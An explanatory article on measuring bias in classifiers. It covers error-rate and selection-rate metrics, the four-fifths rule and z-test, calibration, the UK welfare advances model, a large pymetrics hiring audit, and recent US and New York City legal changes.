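# Measuring bias in classifiers: the statistical metrics, their conflicts, and the case for human review

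## What a bias metric measures

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Lenders use classifiers to sort loan applicants by risk, and welfare agencies use them to pick out claims that may contain errors. A bias metric is a statistic that compares how a classifier treats different groups of people, for example how often it selects or misclassifies members of each group. Researchers in educational testing already knew similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*. Software now computes these metrics automatically, and whether people must also review the underlying cases depends on what information the metrics contain.

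### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, a number meant to rise with the likelihood of some outcome, and then flag every case whose score exceeds a threshold. The score need not come from machine learning. *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. Treating everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes applies a threshold to a score. The index also tends to overstate risk for tall people, so its mistakes affect one group more than another. Raising a threshold produces fewer needless flags but more missed cases, so whoever sets it is judging, openly or not, which mistake is worse.

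The target is what the designers built the classifier to predict, such as whether a benefit claim contains an error. The label is the recorded answer for a particular case, such as "wrong" or "correct", which an inspector enters after checking the claim. Labels can be mistaken, and a target can differ from what the system's users care about. The base rate of a group is the share of its cases whose label is positive. If inspectors find errors in 400 of a group's 1,000 claims, its base rate is 40%.

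A working example comes from the United Kingdom, where new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit can request an advance before their first regular payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a classifier that outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent. Its target comes from the outcomes of past requests. An employee approves or declines requests with high scores. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

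In a bias metric, a group is any set of people who share a characteristic that the analyst has chosen to compare. The classifier may never receive that characteristic as an input, but many ordinary facts about a person correlate slightly with sex or ethnicity, and a model that combines enough of them can behave much as if it did. The analyst needs data on the characteristic, and often lacks it. In the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), too few of the flagged claimants had answered the equality questionnaire to meet the department's 70% minimum. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure, and it also compared groups by nationality, reported illness and couple status to learn more about the model's behavior.

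### The two-by-two table

Once a case has both a prediction and a label, it falls into one of four cells. A case is conventionally called "positive" when it has the outcome the classifier is meant to detect, even if that outcome is unwelcome.

A hypothetical benefits office runs a classifier over 2,000 claims, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the classifier flags some of them for checking. To find out how well it works, the office later checks all 2,000. In group A, 400 claims are wrong. The classifier flagged 300 of these and missed 100, and it also flagged 100 correct claims. In group B, 200 claims are wrong. The classifier flagged 150 of these and missed 50, and it also flagged 50 correct claims.

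| | Claim was wrong | Claim was correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: 300 in A, 150 in B | False positive: 100 in A, 50 in B |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: 100 in A, 50 in B | True negative: 500 in A, 750 in B |

Two groups, two possible predictions and two possible labels make eight combinations, and a metric of this family can use only the number of cases in each. *Classification* makes the general point that when every variable has two values, eight numbers determine whether a classifier meets any of the standard criteria. The metrics differ only in which counts they divide by which.

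| Rate | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Wrong claims by all claims | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Flagged claims by all claims | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged correct claims by all correct claims | 100/600 = 16.7% | 50/800 = 6.25% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Missed wrong claims by all wrong claims | 100/400 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |
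| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged wrong claims by all flagged claims | 300/400 = 75% | 150/200 = 75% |
| Accuracy | Right predictions by all claims | 800/1,000 = 80% | 900/1,000 = 90% |

A gap is the difference between two groups on one of these rows. Several rows have a complement with its own name, which makes the literature look more varied than it is. One minus the PPV is the false discovery rate, which is 25% in both groups, and one minus the FNR is the true positive rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists these pairs and notes that requiring equality on one metric in a pair is the same as requiring it on the other.

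Accuracy, the most familiar of the rates, is a poor guide. A classifier that flagged nobody would catch no errors, yet it would classify 80% of group B correctly, since 800 of the group's 1,000 claims are correct.

### One system, several verdicts

Whether this office's classifier appears biased depends on which metric is correctly calculated from the same eight counts. Someone who has filed a correct claim has a one-in-six chance of a needless check in group A and a one-in-sixteen chance in group B. A caseworker who opens flagged files finds an error in three out of four in both groups. An auditor worried about lost money sees that the classifier misses a quarter of the wrong claims in each group.

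The selection rate needs particular care because it mixes wrong and correct claims. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) draws the contrast with error rates, which look only at cases that share a label: the selection rate also depends on the base rate. In full,

selection rate = (1 − FNR) × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

For group A this gives 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.167 × 0.60, or 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. For group B it gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.0625 × 0.80, or 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. If the classifier selected 16.7% of correct claims in group B, the same FPR as in group A, group B's selection rate would rise to 28.3%, still 11.7 points below group A's. More than half of the selection gap would therefore remain with identical error rates, only because the groups have different base rates. The office could not remove every gap by adjusting thresholds either, since an imperfect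 classifier cannot have equal FPR, FNR and PPV in two groups whose base rates differ.

The British model shows a similar split. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but employees declined the referred requests of both groups at almost the same rate (a ratio of 0.97, not significantly different from 1). The first ratio compares selection rates and the second compares PPV, with the employee's refusal as the label. In the invented office, the same two ratios are 2.0 and 1.0.

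The department considers it a good sign when the two ratios move together, so it listed nationality among the inconsistencies that called for retraining the model. That test is questionable because the invented office would fail it too, even though its classifier flags group A twice as often where errors are twice as common, and its flags are equally reliable in both groups. The age result is harder to explain away. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct.

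Readers need to know what "positive" means in each study before they compare published figures. In the benefits office it means a suspect claim, so a high FPR burdens the group that has it. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) studies tasks in which the positive label is the favorable outcome, so a high FPR means that many of a group's unqualified members receive that outcome. *Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion. The meaning of the FNR also flips. In hiring it is the share of suitable people who are turned away, and in the benefits office it is the share of wrong claims that nobody checked.

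### A gap and a judgment about it

The word "bias" can refer to the gap or to the judgment that the gap is wrong, and much disagreement about classifiers comes from confusing the two. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the moral or legal question about that fact. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) define bias as the violation of a relevant symmetry standard, and say a violation may be harmful, harmless or even useful. They ask anyone who alleges bias to specify which standard the system breaks and why breaking it is undesirable in that setting. For the invented office, a proper allegation would be roughly that people with correct claims should face the same risk of a check whatever their group, that they do not, and that this matters because a check takes up their time and worries them. The eight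 counts support the claim that the risks differ, but the claims that the risks should be equal and that the difference matters need a separate argument.

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) uses "bias" differently, to mean a direct causal effect that is unjustified, so an observed difference might be a bias, part of a wider disparity, or neither. That usage is closer to everyday speech, but the metrics can't measure bias in this sense because the two-by-two table doesn't show what caused a difference. A gap in selection could come from a caseworker's spite toward group A, or from an inequality elsewhere in society that the office had no part in. Using "bias" for the measured gap and "unfair" for the judgment has the practical advantage that people can agree on the size of a gap even when they disagree about whether it is unfair.

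That argument is an old one in employment testing. In *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, Tippins spoke for the professional society of industrial psychologists at a US hearing on algorithmic fairness. She told the commissioners that testing professionals reject equal outcomes as a definition of fairness but still treat unequal outcomes as a reason to investigate the cause.

Organisations have judged the Advances model very differently. The Department for Work and Pensions found "minimal concerns of discrimination", noting that approved requests the model had flagged took a median of one day longer to pay. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, wrote in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the model was over-referring older claimants and non-UK nationals, who were therefore more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims. The IMA,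 which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, discussed the assessment with the department and said it was assured by the safeguards (IMA, 2026). Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that published *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, had called the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". The department and the auditor were reading the same ratios, and they differ largely over how much weight to give a needless request for evidence.

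### Two kinds of human involvement

Agencies often answer concerns about bias by pointing to the people in the process. In November 2026, the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the department's assurance that staff would make all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had stated in a written answer, published as the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no such model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Such assurances concern what happens to an individual claim after a model selects it.

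Case-by-case oversight means that a person sees the model's advice on each case and may override it. Human quality review means that people examine a sample of cases, the labels or the system's purpose, separately from individual decisions. People see different evidence in each role. A caseworker in the invented office who handles only flagged claims will find errors in 75% of them for both groups. The caseworker can't tell from these claims that people with correct claims in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The caseworker can clear the 150 correct claims that were flagged, but only after the claimants have gone through a check, and will never see the 150 wrong claims that the classifier missed.

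Finding false negatives requires someone to review cases the classifier did not flag. Partly for this purpose, the Department for Work and Pensions sends employees a random sample of the requests for advances that its model rated low-risk. It mixes them with high-risk referrals and does not tell employees the risk rating or that a model made the referral. An employee therefore still decides each request, as in ordinary case-by-case oversight, but without seeing the model's advice. The department also uses the sampled decisions for quality review.

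The department already samples benefit payments on a larger scale to estimate fraud and error for its annual accounts. In 2025–26, the samples covered benefits making up 91% of spending (Davies, 2026, *Report on Accounts*). Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, disputes some of the resulting labels. The department records certain overpayments as the claimant's error even where its own files showed the claimant's other benefits. He argues that these are official errors, an objection that a caseworker deciding a single claim would not be in a position to raise.

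Case-by-case oversight and random review also fail in different ways. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) distinguishes flaws in a fraud model from the habits of the examiners who use it, such as relying too heavily on its risk score. Evidence of that habit counts directly against case-by-case oversight, but less against random review in which the reviewer never sees the score. That reviewer can still share the mistaken assumptions of whoever labeled the cases.

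## Comparing how often each group is selected

The simplest bias metrics use nothing but selection rates. A classifier meets demographic parity when it selects the same share of every group. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source software toolkit, gives the condition as

E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)] for every group a.

Here h(X) is the classifier's decision on a case with features X, equal to 1 if it selects the case and 0 if not, and A is the person's group. The average of ones and zeros is the proportion of ones, so the equation means that each group's selection rate equals the overall rate.

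Real systems rarely achieve exact parity, so analysts report how far they are from it. The difference form subtracts the lowest group's selection rate from the highest, so 0 means parity. The ratio form divides the lowest rate by the highest, so 1 means parity. The hypothetical benefits office flagged 40% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, which gives a difference of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 0.5.

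Employment lawyers use a version called the impact ratio, which divides a group's rate of favorable decisions by the highest rate of any group. In the benefits office, the decision that favors a claimant is not to flag the claim. The classifier left 60% of group A's claims and 80% of group B's unflagged, so group A's impact ratio is 60/80 = 0.75.

The difference is 20 points whichever outcome the analyst counts, but the ratio is 0.5 for one outcome and 0.75 for the other, and the gap between the two ratios grows when flags are rare. The British advances model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. If it had referred 5% of UK nationals, it would have referred about 11% of non-UK nationals, and the impact ratio for requests not referred would have been 0.93, which looks reassuring. A ratio published without the two rates behind it is therefore hard to interpret.

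### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, published in the Code of Federal Regulations. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, the agencies would generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group, and would generally not treat a higher ratio as such evidence.

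The same paragraph allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

Analysts often check statistical significance with a two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would tend to produce:

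z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The two groups have favorable rates s₁ and s₂ and contain n₁ and n₂ people. The favorable rate for everyone combined is p. If the groups had the same underlying rate, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only about 5% of samples. By convention, a result outside that range is called statistically significant.

The rule has no legal force in a benefits office, but the arithmetic is the same. The office left 1,400 of its 2,000 claims unflagged, so p is 0.70. The denominator is √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.002), or about 0.0205, and z is −0.20/0.0205, or about −9.8. Group A's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

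The ratio and the test measure different things. If the office had handled only ten claims from each group and left six unflagged in one group and eight in the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only about −1.0. With 100,000 claims in each group, unflagged rates of 79% and 80% would produce a z of about −5.5 and an impact ratio of 0.99. Almost any gap becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample, however little it matters.

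### What selection rates leave out

Demographic parity requires no labels. The office could have calculated its ratio of 0.75 on the day the classifier ran, before anyone had checked any claims. This is a large practical advantage in hiring, since an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Mistakes in the labels also can't distort the metric.

However, the metric does not measure whether the classifier selected the right people. In the benefits office, 400 of group A's claims and 200 of group B's were wrong. A perfect classifier would have flagged exactly those claims, and its impact ratio would have been 600/800, or 0.75. The office's actual classifier has the same ratio, although it made 300 mistakes.

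A bad system can also pass this test. Suppose the office flagged 300 wrong claims in group A after careful study, then met its quota for group B by flagging 300 claims at random. Both selection rates would be 30%, and the impact ratio would be 1. But about 240 of the random flags would be on correct claims, so the office would check 30% of group B's correct claims and none of group A's. Fairlearn cites a similar textbook case, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly then perform worse, which gives their group a poor track record for the next round of hiring.

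According to Fairlearn, equal selection rates make most sense as a goal when the data misrepresents the people in it, for instance because past managers marked down qualified women, or when the data accurately reflects unjust conditions. If neither is true, the metric may not be a meaningful measure of fairness. Determining whether either is true requires evidence beyond the selection rates.

### Comparing people in the same position

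Part of a raw gap may come from the kinds of cases each group brings. An analyst can examine this by splitting the cases into strata, such as the job people applied for or the qualification they hold, and comparing selection rates inside each one. The condition then becomes

E[h(X) | A = a, D = d] = E[h(X) | D = d],

where D is the stratum. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are the standard illustration. Men had a higher acceptance rate than women overall. By department, as Fairlearn recounts the study, only four of 85 showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the departments that turned most people away.

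The benefits office could have the same pattern. Suppose the classifier flags half of all claims that include housing costs and a tenth of all other claims, whatever the claimant's group. If 750 of group A's 1,000 claims include housing costs, the classifier flags 375 of those and 25 of the rest, or 400 in all. If 250 of group B's 1,000 claims include them, it flags 125 of those and 75 of the rest, or 200 in all. The 20-point gap between the groups' flag rates is entirely due to the mix of claims.

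Whether that excuses the gap depends on why the mix differs. If claimants in group A rent more often, and rent is harder to report correctly, the stratified comparison is more informative. If the office's staff steer group A toward a more complicated form, stratifying by form would hide a practice that an auditor should find. An analyst should therefore stratify only by characteristics they can defend as legitimate reasons for different treatment. Finer strata also contain fewer people, which makes it harder to tell a real gap from chance.

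### Four million job applications

Berkeley's pooled figures showed a gap that mostly disappeared within individual departments. Pooling can also hide gaps, and the best evidence of this comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could not edit or veto the research.

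Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers count a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, and the researchers consider it very likely that employers rejected anyone the model did not recommend.

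They counted adverse impact only where a group's impact ratio fell below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. They first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had in its own earlier analysis, and then tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact | Share after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
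| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled data, but separate tests of each position showed adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of 772 positions. Correcting for the false alarms that hundreds of tests will produce reduces the share from 17.6% to 10.6% of positions. Those positions were popular, drawing 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of their total, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the figures are 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from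 Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The pooled figures hide this because a model that favors a group for one job offsets a model that disfavors it for another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. Pooling by occupation hides nearly as much. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet one in six positions showed adverse impact even after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on ten or fewer positions.

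The per-position analysis is the right one for this rule because the guidelines concern an employer's selection process for a job, and applicants don't apply to pymetrics itself. The results are also striking because the company tries to remove such disparities from every model before a client uses it. The disparities may have arisen because applicants differed from the people on whom the company tested its models, but the researchers could not see enough of the development process to know.

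Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers did not guess it, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they could test for bias against Black applicants in fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. They expect they undercounted the affected people and positions. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be off in either direction if applicants who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

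Like every selection-rate comparison, the study does not measure how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. They also could not tell whether another procedure would have served the employers equally well with smaller gaps. Stanford HAI's summary is less careful. It states that the system "discriminated", which an impact ratio alone cannot establish, and it misreports 26% of applications from Black applicants as 26% of Black applicants.

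A vendor could equalize selection rates across groups and still reject the same individuals repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. As a check, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the rate of repeated rejection closely matched what independent decisions would produce. They also ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But an applicant choosing among a more realistic set of jobs would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

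### What a ratio below 0.8 establishes

Under the guidelines, a finding of adverse impact helped an enforcement agency decide where to look. The employer could then justify the procedure by validating it, which usually meant showing that it predicted or represented performance on the job. Software nevertheless often treats 0.8 as a pass mark, and researchers sometimes call a model fair once it scores higher. Fairlearn says that outside US federal employment law the rule "has no validity". That is slightly too strong, because an impact ratio is a simple way to find gaps that deserve an explanation in any field, but nothing about lending or welfare makes 0.8 the right threshold for concern.

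Even in employment law, the ratio bears on only part of a case. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that an employer can violate Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, without intending to discriminate. The employer had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the work, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. Lawyers call liability for this kind of unintentional discrimination disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

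An employee who brings such a claim must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defense succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio is evidence of disparate impact, while the later steps depend on the job and the available alternatives.

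### The federal retreat since 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability in employment. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In September 2025 the commission announced that it would end its investigations of these complaints, as the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott recounted in a letter to its chair.

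The legal argument for the retreat came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

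The office reads Title VII as reaching only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office would presume that tests and background checks are job-related, and would require employees to prove both specific causation and an equally effective alternative. Statistics could still be used as evidence of intent. The opinion does not change how an impact ratio is calculated, but it greatly weakens the ratio's legal consequences.

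Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies dispute this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, they object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and omits how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination claim. Their objection has merit, because the majority told employers when they may act on a feared disparate impact and did not strike down disparate-impact liability. The office's concern about incentives is also valid, but it is a stronger argument against treating 0.8 as a quota than against measuring the gap and checking whether the test predicts anything.

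The agencies acted on the opinion anyway. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). In its published plan, the commission had expected the change to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review quotes it as saying that the change "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of the guidelines.

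The commissioners also voted 2–1 that day to stop collecting yearly reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' employees, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not be used to calculate an impact ratio, but investigators used them to decide which companies to examine. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the agency can still subpoena the data when it needs them. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but would make it harder to prove.

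The 1991 statute remains in force despite these changes. Employers still face the risk of disparate-impact claims, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advised them before the vote. But the federal agency that used to pursue such claims no longer does so, and the courts have not yet settled how much of the Justice Department's interpretation they will accept.

### New York City's audit law

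New York City requires employers to make this calculation. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and notice to candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, calls these "disparate impact audits" rather than bias audits, because they measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

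The city's guidance also has the weakness that the pymetrics data revealed, because it lets a vendor give an auditor the combined records of many employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the official worked example as merging all these records before calculating the ratios. Such an audit of pymetrics would have produced the pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. The researchers recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position instead.

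Enforcement has also been weak. Employers have considerable discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool. Those that do so publish nothing, so an outsider can't tell an employer with no covered tool from one that ignores the rules. The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Its December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one.

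According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so a city that relies on complaints will hear about few of these employers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

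## Comparing errors, scores and matched cases

An organization that knows the right answer for each case can compare the groups' mistakes as well as their selection rates. It can also compare what a given score means in each group, or change one detail of a case and see whether the decision changes. Different people have reason to care about each comparison, and a system that does well on one can still give someone a fair complaint based on another.

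### Wrong flags and missed cases

The false positive rate for group a is

FPR = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).

Y is the label, and the vertical bar means "given that". In the hypothetical benefits office, Y is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one. The false negative rate reverses both values: FNR = P(h(X) = 0 | Y = 1, A = a). The office's FPR is 16.7% in group A and 6.25% in group B, a gap of 10.4 points, and its FNR gap is zero.

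The FPR gap matters to a claimant in group A who filled in the form correctly but still had to find old bank statements. The FNR gap matters most where a flag brings help, as when a hospital's classifier picks out patients for extra care and passes over someone who is sick. Both rates are averages over easy and hard cases, so a group whose correct claims tend to be complicated may have a higher FPR even when the classifier treats identical claims identically.

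Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned these rates into two widely used criteria. Equalized odds requires that

P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y, A = a)

be the same in every group, both for y = 0 and for y = 1, which means equal FPR and equal FNR. Equal opportunity requires this only for y = 1. Their example is lending, where the positive label means that a person repays. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, and the criterion sets no condition for people who would default.

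Equal opportunity is meant to ensure that people who deserve the good outcome are equally likely to get it. In the benefits office, those are the people with correct claims. The classifier fails this test because it does not flag 83.3% of them in group A and 93.75% in group B. Copying the second formula unchanged would misleadingly show a pass, because a positive label in this office means a wrong claim, and the classifier catches 75% of wrong claims in both groups.

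For equalized odds, Fairlearn calculates both gaps and reports the larger one, which is 10.4 points here. Its ratio version reports the smaller of the two ratios, 6.25/16.7 or about 0.38. Either number is convenient for a dashboard, but the reader can't tell from it which kind of mistake is unequal. The guide recommends equalized odds where the two kinds of mistake matter about equally, and equal opportunity where missing a true positive does much more harm than an extra false positive. It also calls equalized odds "stricter" than demographic parity, which is wrong, since neither implies the other. A perfect classifier in the benefits office would satisfy equalized odds but not demographic parity, because it would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

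One of the main arguments Hardt and colleagues give for their criteria is that a perfect classifier always passes. Another is about incentives. A lender that knows little about a minority group will make more mistakes about its members, and without some constraint those members bear the consequences. Under equalized odds, the lender can't be more accurate for the majority than for the minority, so it has a reason to collect better data on the minority.

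Until it does, equality may come from treating the better-served group worse. Hardt and colleagues describe a way to repair a finished classifier by randomly changing some of its decisions, with different probabilities for each group. Suppose the benefits office randomly clears about 4% of group B's flagged claims and flags about 11% of its unflagged ones. Group B's FPR rises to 16.7% and its FNR stays at 25%, so the office now meets equalized odds exactly. But it checks about 83 more correct claims in group B than before, and the same number in group A. If the office has only the yes-or-no flags, this is the best the method can do, short of flagging nobody or everybody. With the underlying scores, the office would have more options.

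The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups' shares of correct decisions, P(h(X) = Y | A = a). In the benefits office it is 10 points. It suits the complaint that a product works badly for some people, as when facial recognition fails more often on darker skin. It is less suitable when the two kinds of mistake are very different, because it counts them equally. Suppose the office's classifier caught every wrong claim in group A but also flagged 200 correct ones, and flagged nobody in group B. Accuracy would be 80% in both groups, although only people in group A would be checked and none of group B's wrong claims would be caught.

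A community organization might care less about rates among correct claims than about how many of its members go through a needless check. The measure for this is the share of the whole group that the classifier wrongly flags:

P(h(X) = 1 and Y = 0 | A = a) = FPR × (1 − base rate).

Wrongly flagged claims make up 10% of all claims in group A and 5% in group B. The ratio between these shares is 2.0, while the ratio between the groups' FPRs is 2.7, because group A has fewer correct claims that could be wrongly flagged. In extreme cases, the share can mislead. If 900 of a group's 1,000 claims were wrong and the classifier flagged all 100 correct ones, the share would still be 10%, although every honest claimant in the group would have faced a check. Reports sometimes use "false positive rate" for both figures, so it helps to check the denominator.

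### What a flag or a score is worth

A caseworker who opens a flagged file wants to know how likely it is to contain an error. Predictive parity requires that this likelihood,

PPV = P(Y = 1 | h(X) = 1, A = a),

be the same in every group. In the benefits office it is 75% in both. Flagged claimants have an interest in it too. The British advances model's referrals of older claimants were less often correct, so an older claimant could reasonably object that a flag was weaker evidence against them than against somebody younger.

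Predictive parity ignores everyone the classifier did not flag. It also lets correct flags offset wrong ones, even though the correct flags do nothing for the people wrongly flagged. Group A's PPV is no lower than group B's, despite 100 needless checks, because the classifier also caught 300 wrong claims in group A.

Many systems show staff a score as well as a flag. A score R is calibrated within groups if

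P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

for every score r and every group a. Among claims with a score of 0.6, then, 60% should turn out to be wrong in group A and 60% in group B. Anyone who has to act on the number has an interest in this, for instance a manager who decides how much staff time a claim at 0.6 deserves. So does a claimant whose group gets 0.6 for claims that are wrong only 40% of the time.

To check calibration, an analyst sorts each group's cases by score and divides them into bins, often ten. The analyst then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its observed share of positive labels on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. A calibrated score produces points near the diagonal. The score overstates the risk where points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above. If one group's line runs below the other's, the same score means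 less risk in that group. Printing the number of cases beside each point helps, since the share in a bin of 20 claims can easily be off by 20 percentage points by chance. A single average over all the bins can hide errors that the plot shows, because a score that is too high for some claims and too low for others can look right on average.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the office picks a threshold. Suppose the office tries a new model that gives each claim one of three scores, and later checks every claim.

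| Score | Group A: claims | Of which wrong | Group B: claims | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 72 | 120 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 580 | 58 | 830 | 83 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the base rates are still 40% and 20%. If the office flags everything above 0.5, it flags 420 claims in group A, of which 342 are wrong, for a PPV of 81.4%. In group B it flags 170, of which 117 are wrong, for a PPV of 68.8%. When a score is calibrated, the PPV is the average score of the flagged cases. Most of group A's flagged claims score 0.9 and most of group B's score 0.6, so the averages differ even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

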